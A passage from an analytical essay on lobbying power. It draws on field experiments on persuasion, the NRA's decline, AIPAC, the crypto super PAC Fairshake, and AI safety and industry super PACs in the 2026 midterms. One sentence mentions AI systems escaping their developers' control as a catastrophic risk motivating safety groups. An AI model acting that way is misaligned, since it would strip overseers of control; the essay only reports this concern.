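| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Labeling attendees as donors had little effect on whether an office granted a meeting, but a large effect on which officials attended. The percentages come from small numbers. Five members of Congress met the "donors" and three met the "constituents", a difference that could be due to chance. The difference for senior staff as a whole is very unlikely to be due to chance.

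It isn't clear why the label worked. An office might have hoped for a contribution or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. Repayment for past gifts is an unlikely explanation, because nothing in the emails indicated that anyone had given to that particular member. A politician may pay attention to donors who have never given to her, in case they give to her or her opponent next time.

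Getting a meeting also doesn't mean winning a vote. Nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some were from offices that had never answered the email. Kalla and Broockman point out that nine is too few to tell whether access had any effect, and the bill never came to a vote. Access might matter more on a technical question, where a legislator has no firm opinion, than on a bill her party has already taken a side on.

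### Persuading voters

Campaigns have little direct effect on how people vote in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it didn't try to persuade. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect was about zero. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate from the earlier studies was that a campaign won over about 1 in 800 voters it contacted, and the upper end of the estimate was about 1 in 175.

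Campaigns can persuade voters well before an election, but the effect wears off. In late August and early September 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 percentage points among the people they talked to. By election day the effect had disappeared.

Party labels are probably a large part of the reason. By November, voters have heard from both sides, and most can tell from the label which candidate they are likely to agree with. In a primary, all the candidates share a party, so voters need some other way to choose, and they may first learn about a challenger from an advertisement.

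A small test in North Carolina fits this explanation. Canvassers left voters with leaflets about two races, one for governor and one for a state Supreme Court seat. The ballot did not show the candidates' parties in the court race, and support for the canvassers' candidate there rose by about 9 points. The effect in the governor's race was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

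The evidence from primaries is thin. The review's seven estimates average 4.5 points, which Kalla and Broockman treat as a clear effect, but the margin of error runs from -1.4 to 10.4 and so includes zero. The most precise positive estimate comes from a study in which campaign mail raised a candidate's support by 1.4 points, with a range of 0.6 to 2.2. In one of Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, canvassing in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor raised support by about 11 points, measured a week later. The seven estimates cover mail, phone calls and canvassing, but not the multimillion-dollar television campaigns that super PACs now run in primaries.

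### What a vote costs

These estimates give a rough price for winning over one voter. Suppose a mailing costs $1 per household and each household has one voter. With an effect of 1.4 points, a primary campaign wins over one voter for every 71 it writes to, so each costs about $70. A general election campaign that wins over 1 in 800 pays about $800 for each.

Primaries also have fewer voters, so a lobby needs to persuade fewer people. The table compares a hypothetical primary and general election in which the lobby's candidate is set to lose by 6 points. Each voter who switches narrows the gap by two votes, so 3 in every 100 have to switch to close it.

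| | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|
| People voting | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost of one mailing to all of them | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Voters won over by one mailing | 700 | 375 |
| Voters needed for a tie | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| Total cost, if every mailing works as well as the first | About $110,000 | $7.2 million |

The primary is about 70 times cheaper than the general election, although the true ratio could be very different. The general election figure covers every kind of campaign contact, including canvassing. Mail and advertising alone did somewhat better, persuading about 1 voter in 360, which would cut the cost per vote to around $360 and the total to about $3.2 million. That estimated effect is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

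Repeated mailings also presumably work less well than the first. But even if they were only a tenth as effective, the lobby could change the result of the primary for about $1 million. AIPAC's super PAC alone spent about $8.5 million on Cori Bush's race, which had a similar margin.

Television advertising seems to have a small effect even in general elections. Neighbouring counties in the same state sometimes belong to different television markets, so their voters can see very different numbers of advertisements for the same candidates. A comparison of such counties from 2000 to 2018 suggests that an advantage of 100 airings added about 0.02 percentage points in a presidential election, 0.05 in a Senate race, 0.09 in a House race and 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. These estimates need not contradict the experiments, which are too small to detect an effect of a few hundredths of a point.

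The pattern across offices, like the evidence from primaries, supports the explanation that advertising works better where voters know less. In surveys, nearly half of voters could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were. By these estimates, an extra vote costs about $200 in a Senate race and $365 in a presidential one. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race would bring about 10,000 votes, enough to decide a very close contest but few others.

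The gain from advertising mostly disappears if the other side buys just as many advertisements. The big parties and their donors usually match each other in close general elections, but in a primary, a lobby may face a candidate with little money and no comparable group to defend her. A single-issue lobby with $10 million to spend is therefore much more dangerous to an incumbent in a June primary than in the November general election, at least if her seat is safe for her party.

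### Who runs

In all of these experiments, the candidates had already been chosen. A lobby can also help decide who runs, by promising money to a strong challenger before the race begins or by persuading a weak one not to run. AIPAC's efforts to recruit challengers to the Squad suggest that influencing who runs can matter more than advertising.

The effect of a lobby's support on who runs is also much harder to study. If a county prosecutor enters a primary after a lobby promises support, no one can observe whether he would have run anyway. Lobbies also tend to approach people who are already considering a run. Comparing well-funded challengers with poorly funded ones would mostly show that good candidates attract money.

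If money does work this way, though, it could change votes in Congress a great deal. The 30-point gap in Chamber of Commerce scores came from replacing a member with one from the other party. Two Democrats in a primary usually agree on most issues, but a single-issue lobby only needs them to differ on its issue, and it can pick races in which they do.

### Changing policy and defending it

A lobby that wins a seat or a meeting may still fail to change the law. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of whether lobbying changes policy, covers 98 issues in national politics. About 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between those that succeeded and those that failed.

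*Does Money Buy Power* (2007), an earlier paper from the project, says the team interviewed more than 300 people and gathered information on over 1,200 organisations, including their money, members and allies in government. Leech, who co-wrote the book, and Pfaff note that the team followed the issues for four years, and that no other large study of this kind had chosen its issues at random. Random selection helps with the problem Lieberman found in Mearsheimer and Walt's work, since a researcher who picks famous fights will tend to pick ones that a powerful lobby won.

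Money may still help a group succeed, even though the link between the two is weak. Rich groups often oppose one another, and each side of an issue usually contains several groups, so the better-funded side may have only a small advantage. A group may also spend most when it is in trouble.

A more basic reason is that existing policy already reflects who had power in the past. If business groups won a favourable tax rule 20 years ago and now spend money only to keep it, they succeed when nothing changes. A study of policy change would find little return on their lobbying, even if money had shaped the original rule.

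Defenders of the status quo have the advantage because they need to stop a proposal at only one stage. A committee chair can ignore it, or 41 senators can block it. Often it fails because Congress is busy with something else. On most issues, those who want change therefore need unusual attention and support from people in government.

The NRA and AIPAC have both spent much of their time defending existing policy, which is easier than changing it, the NRA by blocking new gun laws and AIPAC by protecting aid that Congress already gives. Their reputations may owe a fair amount to that. A lobby asking Congress for new rules on AI could have as much money or as many committed voters as either and still win less often.

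### Threats, and bills that never come to a vote

Defenders of the donor account can reply that most of this research misses deterrence because it counts only money already given or spent. Kalla and Broockman compare this to judging how much guns help robbers by counting only the guns they fire.

The objection is serious for the close-election results. If both candidates in a race fear a lobby, both will treat it well, and the lobby will gain nothing extra when its favourite wins. Share prices would then not respond to the result, even though the lobby was powerful. Comparing legislators with themselves over time has a similar gap, because a member's fear of future spending can rise while the contributions she receives stay the same.

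Super PACs make this problem worse because the older studies cover a period when lobbies could not easily threaten a member of Congress with several million dollars of hostile advertising. In the 2000 elections, PACs spent about $20 million on independent expenditures. Outside groups spent more than that on one Kentucky House primary in 2026, though inflation accounts for some of the difference.

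Lobbies can also use money to keep an issue off the agenda. The roll-call studies cover only proposals that reached a vote, so they miss any bill that a committee chair shelved. A Cato Institute review of *Lobbying and Policy Change* says that Baumgartner's team thought money secured groups a place in Washington's debates but not victory, and that the concerns of the poor were missing from the agenda.

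These replies are plausible, but if nobody could test them, they would protect the donor account from almost any evidence. One test is to look at what happens when the rules change, because a new limit on giving weakens threats as well as gifts. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined share prices around major decisions on campaign finance rules that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving. If companies had been profiting from threats they never needed to carry out, losing the ability to make them should have lowered the companies' value. The decisions had no apparent effect on share prices.

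That is decent evidence against large hidden returns for companies, but weaker evidence about single-issue lobbies, which have no share price and often no rich opponent. A better test for them would start when a lobby gains a new way to spend money, as AIPAC did when it announced its super PAC in December 2021. Researchers could track the public statements and sponsored bills of House Democrats before and after the announcement, comparing those who were vulnerable in a primary with those who were retiring or had safe seats. If the vulnerable ones became more supportive of Israel before AIPAC had spent anything in their races, and opinion in their districts had not changed, fear of the money would be the most likely reason.

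Anonymous interviews with congressional staff could help too, particularly if researchers recorded how members privately wanted to vote before a lobby made its position known. To study agenda control, researchers could start with problems that the public names in surveys, rather than issues that already have lobbyists, and track which ones get a hearing. An issue with wide support but no organised money behind it might disappear early for other reasons, such as low salience, so researchers would need to compare issues that voters care about equally but that differ in how much money is on each side.

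## What happened when a lobby lost money or voters

Since 2018 the NRA has lost about half its revenue and more than a fifth of its members. If Republicans voted with the NRA because of its money, they should have become more willing to vote against it. AIPAC's donors have kept giving, but many Democratic voters have turned against Israel. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, never had a mass following, and in 2026 it spent heavily on candidates who lost. Other things changed at the same time in each case, so none of them is a clean experiment.

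### A smaller and poorer NRA

ProPublica's *National Rifle Association Of America*, which draws on tax filings, puts the NRA's revenue at $367 million in 2016, $353 million in 2018 and $176 million in 2023. Paddock Post (2026), a blog that also uses the filings, gives $174 million for 2024. The combined revenue of the NRA and its affiliates fell another 13.6 percent in 2025, according to *NRA Slashed Legal Costs, Stalled Decline Despite Continued Member Dues Drop* (2026), from the gun-policy news site The Reload. The group's net assets still grew that year, partly because its legal bills had shrunk.

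Those bills came from a corruption scandal. In 2019 LaPierre and other leaders were accused of misusing the NRA's money, and New York's attorney general later sued to dissolve the organisation. LaPierre resigned in 2024, shortly before a jury found him liable for $5.4 million in damages over spending that included private jets and luxury holidays, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. Some of his allies moved to the NRA Foundation, a sister charity with about $200 million in assets. The NRA has since sued the foundation, accusing it of building a rival donor base.

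A former board member told the newspaper that donors left when the NRA's reformers turned on LaPierre. In ProPublica's data, contributions halved from $124 million in 2016 to $62 million in 2023, and income from programmes, which is mostly dues, fell by slightly more. According to The Reload (2025), dues fell from $170 million in 2018 to about $52 million in 2024. *NRA Drops Members Since Corruption Scandal* (2023), by the gun-control group Giffords, says the NRA had 5.5 million members at its 2018 peak. Political Wire's *The NRA Has Lost More Than a Million Members* (2023) reports that LaPierre told the board it had 4.3 million by early 2023. Dues probably fell faster than membership because the NRA counts life members, who don't pay every year.

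The NRA lost money and members together, so its decline can't cleanly separate the identity account from the donor account. But the trouble started inside the organisation rather than with gun owners losing interest in guns. Someone who stopped paying dues because of LaPierre's use of private jets could still reject any candidate who supports gun control. The decline is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when a lobby's organisation weakens but its supporters still care, although membership figures can't show how many former members stayed politically active.

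The NRA's election spending fell even further than its revenue. It spent over $55 million on federal elections in 2016 and only $10 million in 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that the gun-control side spent over $11 million in 2018. The NRA's revenue was still near its peak that year, so the scandal can't explain the first cut. Much of the gun-control money came from Michael Bloomberg. He provided about a third of the budget of Everytown for Gun Safety, the gun-control group he founded, according to WRAL.

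The NRA recovered in 2020, when it spent over $29 million, according to WUSF (2024). Late in that campaign, Washington Free Beacon's *NRA's 2020 Spending Dwarfs Gun-Control Groups'* (2020) reported that it was outspending gun-control groups. It fell behind again in 2024. That October, Bearing Arms' *How Gun Control Groups Are Threatening Democracy* (2024) reported that gun-control groups were about to outspend the NRA in a presidential cycle for the first time. No one on the gun-rights side filled the gap. The gun industry's trade association and its PACs spent only about $1.1 million, according to Smoking Gun's *NSSF Fails to Fill the Void Left by NRA in 2024 Election*. The 2026 figures below come from The Reload, which the gun-rights blogger Huffman (2026) quotes in *Gun Control Groups are Outspending Us Over Three to One*.

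| Election | Gun-rights spending | Gun-control spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over $55 million (NRA) | Less than the NRA |
| 2018 | $10 million (NRA) | Over $11 million |
| 2020, late in the campaign | $22.4 million (NRA) | $19 million |
| 2024 | $11 million (NRA) | On course in October to exceed the NRA |
| 2026, through August | $3.8 million (PACs of the NRA and two other groups) | $9.7 million (PACs of three groups) |

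These figures cover elections only. In lobbying and direct contributions to candidates, gun-rights groups have remained far ahead, according to OpenSecrets.

### Gun laws while the NRA shrank

At first, gun control seemed to become easier to pass as the NRA's money ran out. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later, over the NRA's objections, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the first major federal gun-control law since the 1990s. It added checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money for red-flag programmes, under which a court can temporarily take guns from someone it considers dangerous. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. Only four had voted for expanded background checks after the Sandy Hook shooting, when the NRA was much richer.

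The 2013 and 2022 votes aren't fully comparable because Republicans were voting for a milder bill in 2022. Its negotiators had left out the general expansion of background checks that failed in 2013.

Most of the Republican senators who voted for the 2022 law also did not have to face voters soon. Fifteen Republican senators were seeking re-election that November, and only two, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Todd Young of Indiana, voted for it. Four of the other supporters were retiring, and the remaining nine would not face voters for at least two years. This was a single vote, though, and Bouton and colleagues found no clear sign that elections affected Republicans in earlier gun votes. Senators who retire may also already be more moderate. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if Republicans feared losing gun owners' votes. Fear of the NRA's money is a weaker explanation, because the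 NRA had so little that year.

Since then, federal gun policy has mostly moved in the NRA's favour. On the day the Senate passed the law, the Supreme Court ruled in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that the Constitution protects carrying a handgun in public for self-defence. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut the $200 federal tax on silencers to zero. In April 2026 the ATF, which enforces federal gun laws, introduced changes that loosened gun rules. *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Gun Safety* (Kozub, 2026), an article on an Everytown website, strongly opposed the changes and put their number at more than 30.

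Some of these gains may result from money the NRA spent when it was rich. It spent heavily to help Donald Trump win in 2016, and Trump then appointed three of the six justices in the *Bruen* majority, who serve for life whether or not the NRA stays solvent. Huffman complained in October 2026 that gun owners had been losing in state legislatures for years, but was less worried than one might expect given the spending gap, because federal judges were striking down the new state laws.

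### The party account

The party account explains more simply why the NRA's decline did so little damage to its cause: Republican politicians support gun rights without pressure from the NRA. By Lacombe's own account, activist members took over the NRA at its 1977 annual meeting in Cincinnati, and in 1980 it endorsed Ronald Reagan for president. Before that, it had to rouse its members each time Congress took up gun control. Lacombe argues that once the NRA had a secure place in the Republican coalition, it often didn't need to, because gun control was "dead on arrival" when Republicans controlled any part of the federal government.

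The majority party's leaders have little reason to schedule a bill that most of their members oppose, so the lobby doesn't have to threaten anyone.

The alliance also changed gun owners. Lacombe argues that for many NRA supporters, owning guns has become tied to being Republican, and often to being rural or evangelical too. The political scientist Lilliana Mason calls such a combination of identities a "mega-identity". This combination helped the NRA keep supporters alarmed when no gun bill was pending, because the group could warn them about the media, socialism or the United Nations instead.

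Trump won again in 2024, and the NRA kept its place in the Republican coalition although it had much less to offer. In 2021 Lacombe had thought that Republicans might abandon Trump and leave the NRA isolated. Republicans in close races could also get help elsewhere. The party's leading Senate super PAC planned to spend $342 million on eight races in 2026, according to Heartland Signal's *Republican PAC reveals $124 million spending plan for Ohio and Michigan Senate* (2026). The NRA spent about 3 percent of that amount on all elections in 2024.

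*Republican voters — not the NRA — are driving the GOP's gun agenda*, a Los Angeles Times column published shortly after the Uvalde shooting, argues that the party follows its voters and that the NRA matters only to the extent that it mobilises them. Its main example is Steve Scalise, a House Republican leader who received about $143,000 from gun-rights donors for the 2020 election and over $1 million from health professionals. He supported gun rights even after a gunman badly wounded him in 2017. The column adds that the NRA ranked 996th among donors to candidates in 2020.

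That ranking leaves out the NRA's own advertising, which cost far more than its donations. But the advertising has since shrunk too, and Republicans have not become more supportive of gun control, so the column is probably right that money doesn't explain their position.

The column is less convincing about which voters Republicans follow. Most Republican gun owners in Pew's 2017 survey supported background checks for private sales, so a party that followed its typical voter would have accepted those checks long ago. The column partly allows for this by specifying the voters who reliably turn out over guns, particularly in Republican primaries, which is close to the identity account. If Lacombe is right that the NRA spent decades shaping how those voters see themselves, a party that responds to them is still responding to the NRA's work.

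Gun policy since 2021 has followed changes in party control more closely than changes in the NRA's income. Democrats held the White House and both chambers when Congress passed the 2022 law, and federal rules loosened after Republicans took over. The pattern is similar in the states. The NRA spent $25,000 on Virginia's 2025 elections, while Everytown spent more than $1.5 million, and Democrats won control with plans for many gun laws. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2026), warned of new gun control in Wisconsin after Democrats won full control there in November 2026. That same month, Ohio's Republican legislature sent the governor a bill that NRA-ILA welcomed.

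A lobby that depends on one party loses when the party loses, even if the reasons have nothing to do with its issue. Knighton (2026) argues in *No, Midterms Don't Signal Waning Influence for 'Gun Lobby'* that voters in the 2026 midterms were reacting to the cost of living, not guns. Knighton writes for a gun-rights site, but the explanation is plausible. Two months before the vote, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that dissatisfaction with the economy and Trump's falling approval were hurting Republicans. This explanation also suggests that gun-control groups' spending advantage contributed little to the Democrats' victory, though the Democrats who won will still vote for gun control.

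In *The NRA is Strong*, the NRA's current chief executive, Hamlin (2026), told readers of *American Rifleman* that their representatives would feel less urgency to listen without a large membership. He was asking them to renew. Rival groups can also speak for gun owners. Pratt's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a Senate committee, on behalf of Gun Owners of America, described the group as Washington's "only no-compromise gun lobby".

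On balance, the NRA's decline is evidence against the donor explanation of the gun lobby's power. It doesn't show how much of the remaining power comes from gun owners and how much from the party, since Republicans would be expected to hold firm in either case. The decline suggests that a politicised identity can keep protecting a policy for years after its main organisation has weakened, at least when a major party has already adopted the cause. A movement without such a party can't count on the same protection.

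### AIPAC keeps its donors and loses Democrats

AIPAC's PAC had passed on $45.9 million to candidates and lawmakers' committees by 31 July 2026, according to *Here Is How Much AIPAC Has Given to Every Member of Congress* (Moore, 2026). No other group that endorses candidates had passed on as much. Moore expected the PAC to exceed its 2024 total. At July's rate of $1.9 million a month, it would finish slightly below the $53 million that AIPAC reported for 2024, but contributions often speed up before an election. AIPAC's super PAC grew faster, from $26 million in 2022 to $37.9 million in 2024 and about $62 million by August 2026, according to OpenSecrets data reported by Michigan Public.

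Voters, meanwhile, were becoming less favourable to Israel. In a 2026 Pew survey, 60 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of the country, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Gallup found in February that 41 percent of Americans sympathised more with the Palestinians and 36 percent more with the Israelis. It was the first time the Palestinians had led in the more than 20 years Gallup had asked the question. The wars in Gaza and Iran had reduced support for Israel, particularly among Democrats.

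AIPAC is a better test of the donor account than the NRA because its money grew while public support shrank. If its power came entirely from donors, Democrats in Congress should have kept roughly the same positions.

In mid-July, 103 House Democrats, a little under half of the total, voted to block $3.3 billion in aid to Israel. Washington Examiner's *Over 100 Democrats voted to end aid to Israel* (2026) calculates that these members had received about $11 million through AIPAC since the 2022 cycle. Many of them had never received any AIPAC money, and only 48 had sought its support since 2022. If the whole $11 million went to those 48, they received an average of about $230,000 each over as many as three election cycles.

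The total also doesn't show when each member last accepted money. A member who took AIPAC's help in 2022 and stopped when the war in Gaza became unpopular was not defying a current donor in July 2026. To judge how much the vote bears on the donor account, we would need to separate members who were still receiving money that summer from those who had already given it up.

Pat Ryan of New York had accepted AIPAC's support and voted for aid to Israel, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Ask her about why AIPAC spent $30 million on her Michigan Senate*. After voting to end the aid, Ryan wrote that he expected to lose AIPAC's support and didn't want it, and he later said he was returning the money. The donor account doesn't easily explain this unless AIPAC's money had begun to lose him more support than it could gain him.

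AIPAC money had apparently become a liability for some Democrats. Candidates boasted in 2026 of refusing AIPAC contributions, and opponents attacked those who took them. AIPAC gets credit for the donations it passes to candidates because records link them to the group, but the same records make the money easy for a candidate's critics to trace.

The largest test came in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary on 4 August, when Abdul El-Sayed, who called Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide, beat Representative Haley Stevens although her side had a money advantage of roughly 12 to 1. Outside groups had spent close to $50 million to help Stevens. AIPAC and its affiliates accounted for close to $30 million of that by mid-July, more than they had ever spent on one race. El-Sayed had spent about $3.2 million on advertising and had about $1 million in outside help.

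This result is surprising because campaign money seems to work best in primaries. One reason may be that Michigan's voters had plenty of chances to learn about these two candidates. El-Sayed also made AIPAC's spending a main theme of the campaign. The pro-Stevens advertisements were about manufacturing and never mentioned Israel, but that tactic works better when voters don't know who is paying. Ken Toltz, who began his political career at AIPAC, told Michigan Public that before 2022 hardly one person in a thousand had heard of it. Spending openly made AIPAC better known to voters, though it also made its threats more credible to politicians.

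El-Sayed's campaign also said it had recruited over 10,000 volunteers, while the Stevens campaign claimed "hundreds". Volunteers on that scale fit the identity account, but they may have come for El-Sayed's wider left-wing programme as much as for Gaza. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez both campaigned for him. Michigan also has the country's largest Arab American population, so Israel could matter more there than in most states.

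The Michigan strategist Adrian Hemond told Cappelletti that Democratic primary voters disliked AIPAC, but that the issue didn't affect how the overwhelming majority of them voted. He may be right, and Stevens may have been a weak candidate. Her campaign raised half as much as El-Sayed's in the most recent fundraising period and had bought almost no advertising of its own until July. But a few percent of voters who do care can decide a close primary, and people who care enough to volunteer can bring in voters who don't care about the issue.

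Earlier in 2026, AIPAC's super PAC spent money to defeat Tom Malinowski in a special House primary in New Jersey. Malinowski, a former congressman, supported Israel but was open to limits on military aid. He lost to Analilia Mejia, a progressive organiser far more critical of Israel. The spending may have helped take votes from Malinowski, but AIPAC couldn't control where they went. A lobby with a bloc of loyal voters could at least have told them whom to support.

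Toltz thinks AIPAC's three election cycles of open spending have achieved nothing, because Congress and the Democratic Party are no more supportive of Israel than before. This test is too harsh, since AIPAC can't be blamed for everything that followed from the war in Gaza, and Democrats might have moved further from Israel without its money. The aid also survived the July vote. But most of the votes to keep it probably came from Republicans, so AIPAC is becoming more dependent on one party, as the NRA did. Its donors could keep Democrats supportive of Israel when few Democratic voters cared about the issue, but they have had much less success now that a substantial number care and disagree with them.

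### Fairshake and the Democratic wave

Fairshake has money but little of the popular support that AIPAC gets from its thousands of committed donors and from some voters who share its aims. After the 2024 elections, Fairshake had a reputation as one of the most dangerous groups in Washington to cross, mainly because of its campaign against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of cryptocurrency. It spent about $40 million against him and, when he lost, announced that he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts", as White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

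Fairshake's share of the credit for Brown's defeat was doubtful even then. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in 2024, while Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown did much better than most Democrats would have. Politicians may have been impressed anyway. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators helped pass a bill the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Fear of Fairshake may have won some of those votes, although a Democrat could also have thought that the industry needed clearer rules. Money should count most on issues like this, which few voters follow.

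Brown ran again in 2026, in a special election for the seat JD Vance had given up to become vice president. He won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than it had spent against him before. The biggest change since his previous run was the political climate, though Brown also had a different opponent. Crypto wasn't the only big spender on the losing side. Heartland Signal reported that the main Republican super PAC planned to spend $124 million in Ohio and Michigan.

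A spokesman for Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to help candidates who lost. These losses barely affected its claimed win rate, which was 91 percent in 2024, because its candidates were favoured in most of the races it counts.

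The Democratic wave explains much of Fairshake's results in November. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections, and had backed a Republican in all three. Its one win was in Nebraska, a strongly Republican state, where it spent about $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn. Republicans lost ground that year even though outside groups spent more on their side ($1.91 billion) than on the Democratic side ($1.71 billion), according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). Fairshake accounted for about 4 percent of all outside spending, so nobody should have expected it to hold back a national swing.

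Primaries are a better test because the candidates belong to the same party, so a swing between parties can't decide the result. White's totals imply that Fairshake won about 9 of its 14 competitive primaries. Crypto super PACs together spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it backing winners. These results are better than November's and agree with the evidence that campaign money has more effect in primaries. But they are not much better than chance, since someone picking sides by coin toss would get at least 9 of 14 races right about a fifth of the time. A group that can read polls should do better than a coin toss even if its advertising has no effect.

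Crypto groups spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, but she won both the nomination and the seat. Researchers could estimate the effect of the money by comparing polls from before and after Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, began advertising, or by comparing the race with similar primaries that Fairshake stayed out of.

White argues that much of the industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that its dominance has now greatly diminished. That seems right for general elections, where candidates in swing seats have seen that $64 million can fail when a candidate's party has a bad year. A Democrat in a safe seat has more reason to stay afraid, because Fairshake can still spend several million dollars against her in a primary over an issue few of her voters follow, and it won more of those contests than it lost.

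## What money has done for AI safety groups so far

AI risk here means the danger that advanced AI systems will cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping their developers' control. People who worry about this risk want Congress to require the companies that build the most powerful systems to test them for such dangers, undergo outside audits and protect employees who report problems.

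In the 2026 midterms, AI safety groups and their opponents in the AI industry both used super PACs much like Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that people had touted these groups as the successor to AIPAC before the industry pulled back.

### The groups and their funders

The largest group on the safety side, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it doesn't have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the smaller Public First PAC mostly funds the other two. FEC filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) show $24.3 million going from the nonprofit to the three committees.

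Public First's best-known donor is Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, and barred it from using either gift to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the restriction surprised people who follow AI politics, most of whom had expected the first gift to pay for campaign advertisements.

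Anthropic's staff gave without that restriction. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First PAC. He and five employees together gave over $2.2 million, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

Most of Public First's early money came from donors other than Anthropic, few of whom the public can identify. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so other donors must have supplied over $60 million. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Public First had faced criticism for disclosing little about its donors.

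Leading the Future, the main group on the other side, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Koltai puts its funding at $125 million. The money came from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Leading the Future also has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

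Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attack candidates, hoping to make the AI industry's support a liability. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million by October (Curi 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Its backers include employees of AI companies and two unions that represent teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

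*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) classes these two groups as "AI populists", who object less to the technology than to who controls it. They are allies of the AI safety movement for now, but their donors are not necessarily worried about an AI catastrophe.

### How much they spent

Published totals differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they cover different things. The highest figure for the super PACs comes from a tracker run by White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

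| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races (White's tracker) |
| $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs, through 6 November (Gage) |
| $44.4 million | The part of that $72.3 million spent by safety groups and AI populists |
| $48 million | Safety groups and individual donors, through mid-October (Curi) |
| More than $80 million | Money Public First alone had raised by 30 June, by its own account |

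Public First can't have spent all of its $80 million on independent expenditures, because all the safety and populist super PACs together reported far less than that to the FEC. Some of the rest probably paid for the nonprofit's other work. Anthropic's gifts could pay only for public education and policy work, and in July Public First announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Groups must report ads that urge people to vote for a candidate, but they often don't have to report ads that only discuss AI policy.

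Adding up what each committee paid out would also count some money twice. Public First PAC had paid out $4.4 million by the time Koltai checked, but $4.3 million of that went to its two sister committees, which then spent it on campaigns.

According to FEC figures, the safety groups and their populist allies outspent the industry's super PACs by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, which few people expected. When Anthropic's restriction became known, Transformer warned that candidates who favoured safety rules might be outspent by even more than they had feared. But Leading the Future held back, and Stan reports that it finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

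Both sides spent little by national standards. The $44.4 million was about 1.2 percent of the outside spending that Semblen counted in House and Senate races.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in June for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, but even that is about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. (Some reports put the cost of the fight at $27 million or more, probably because they include allied groups. One of these, Dream NYC, raised money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.)

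Bores came second in the primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, even though AI safety groups outspent the industry by almost two to one.

The industry didn't gain much from Bores's defeat either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and no AI company had spent heavily to elect him. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune (2026). Unlike Bores, he also supports a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. He is quoted in an article posted by Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

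In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. This is possible, but Calvin is on Bores's side. Bores also had $15 million of friendly spending, and ordinary advertising could explain much of his rise. Polls taken after the attacks began but before Public First's advertisements did would help to separate the two explanations.

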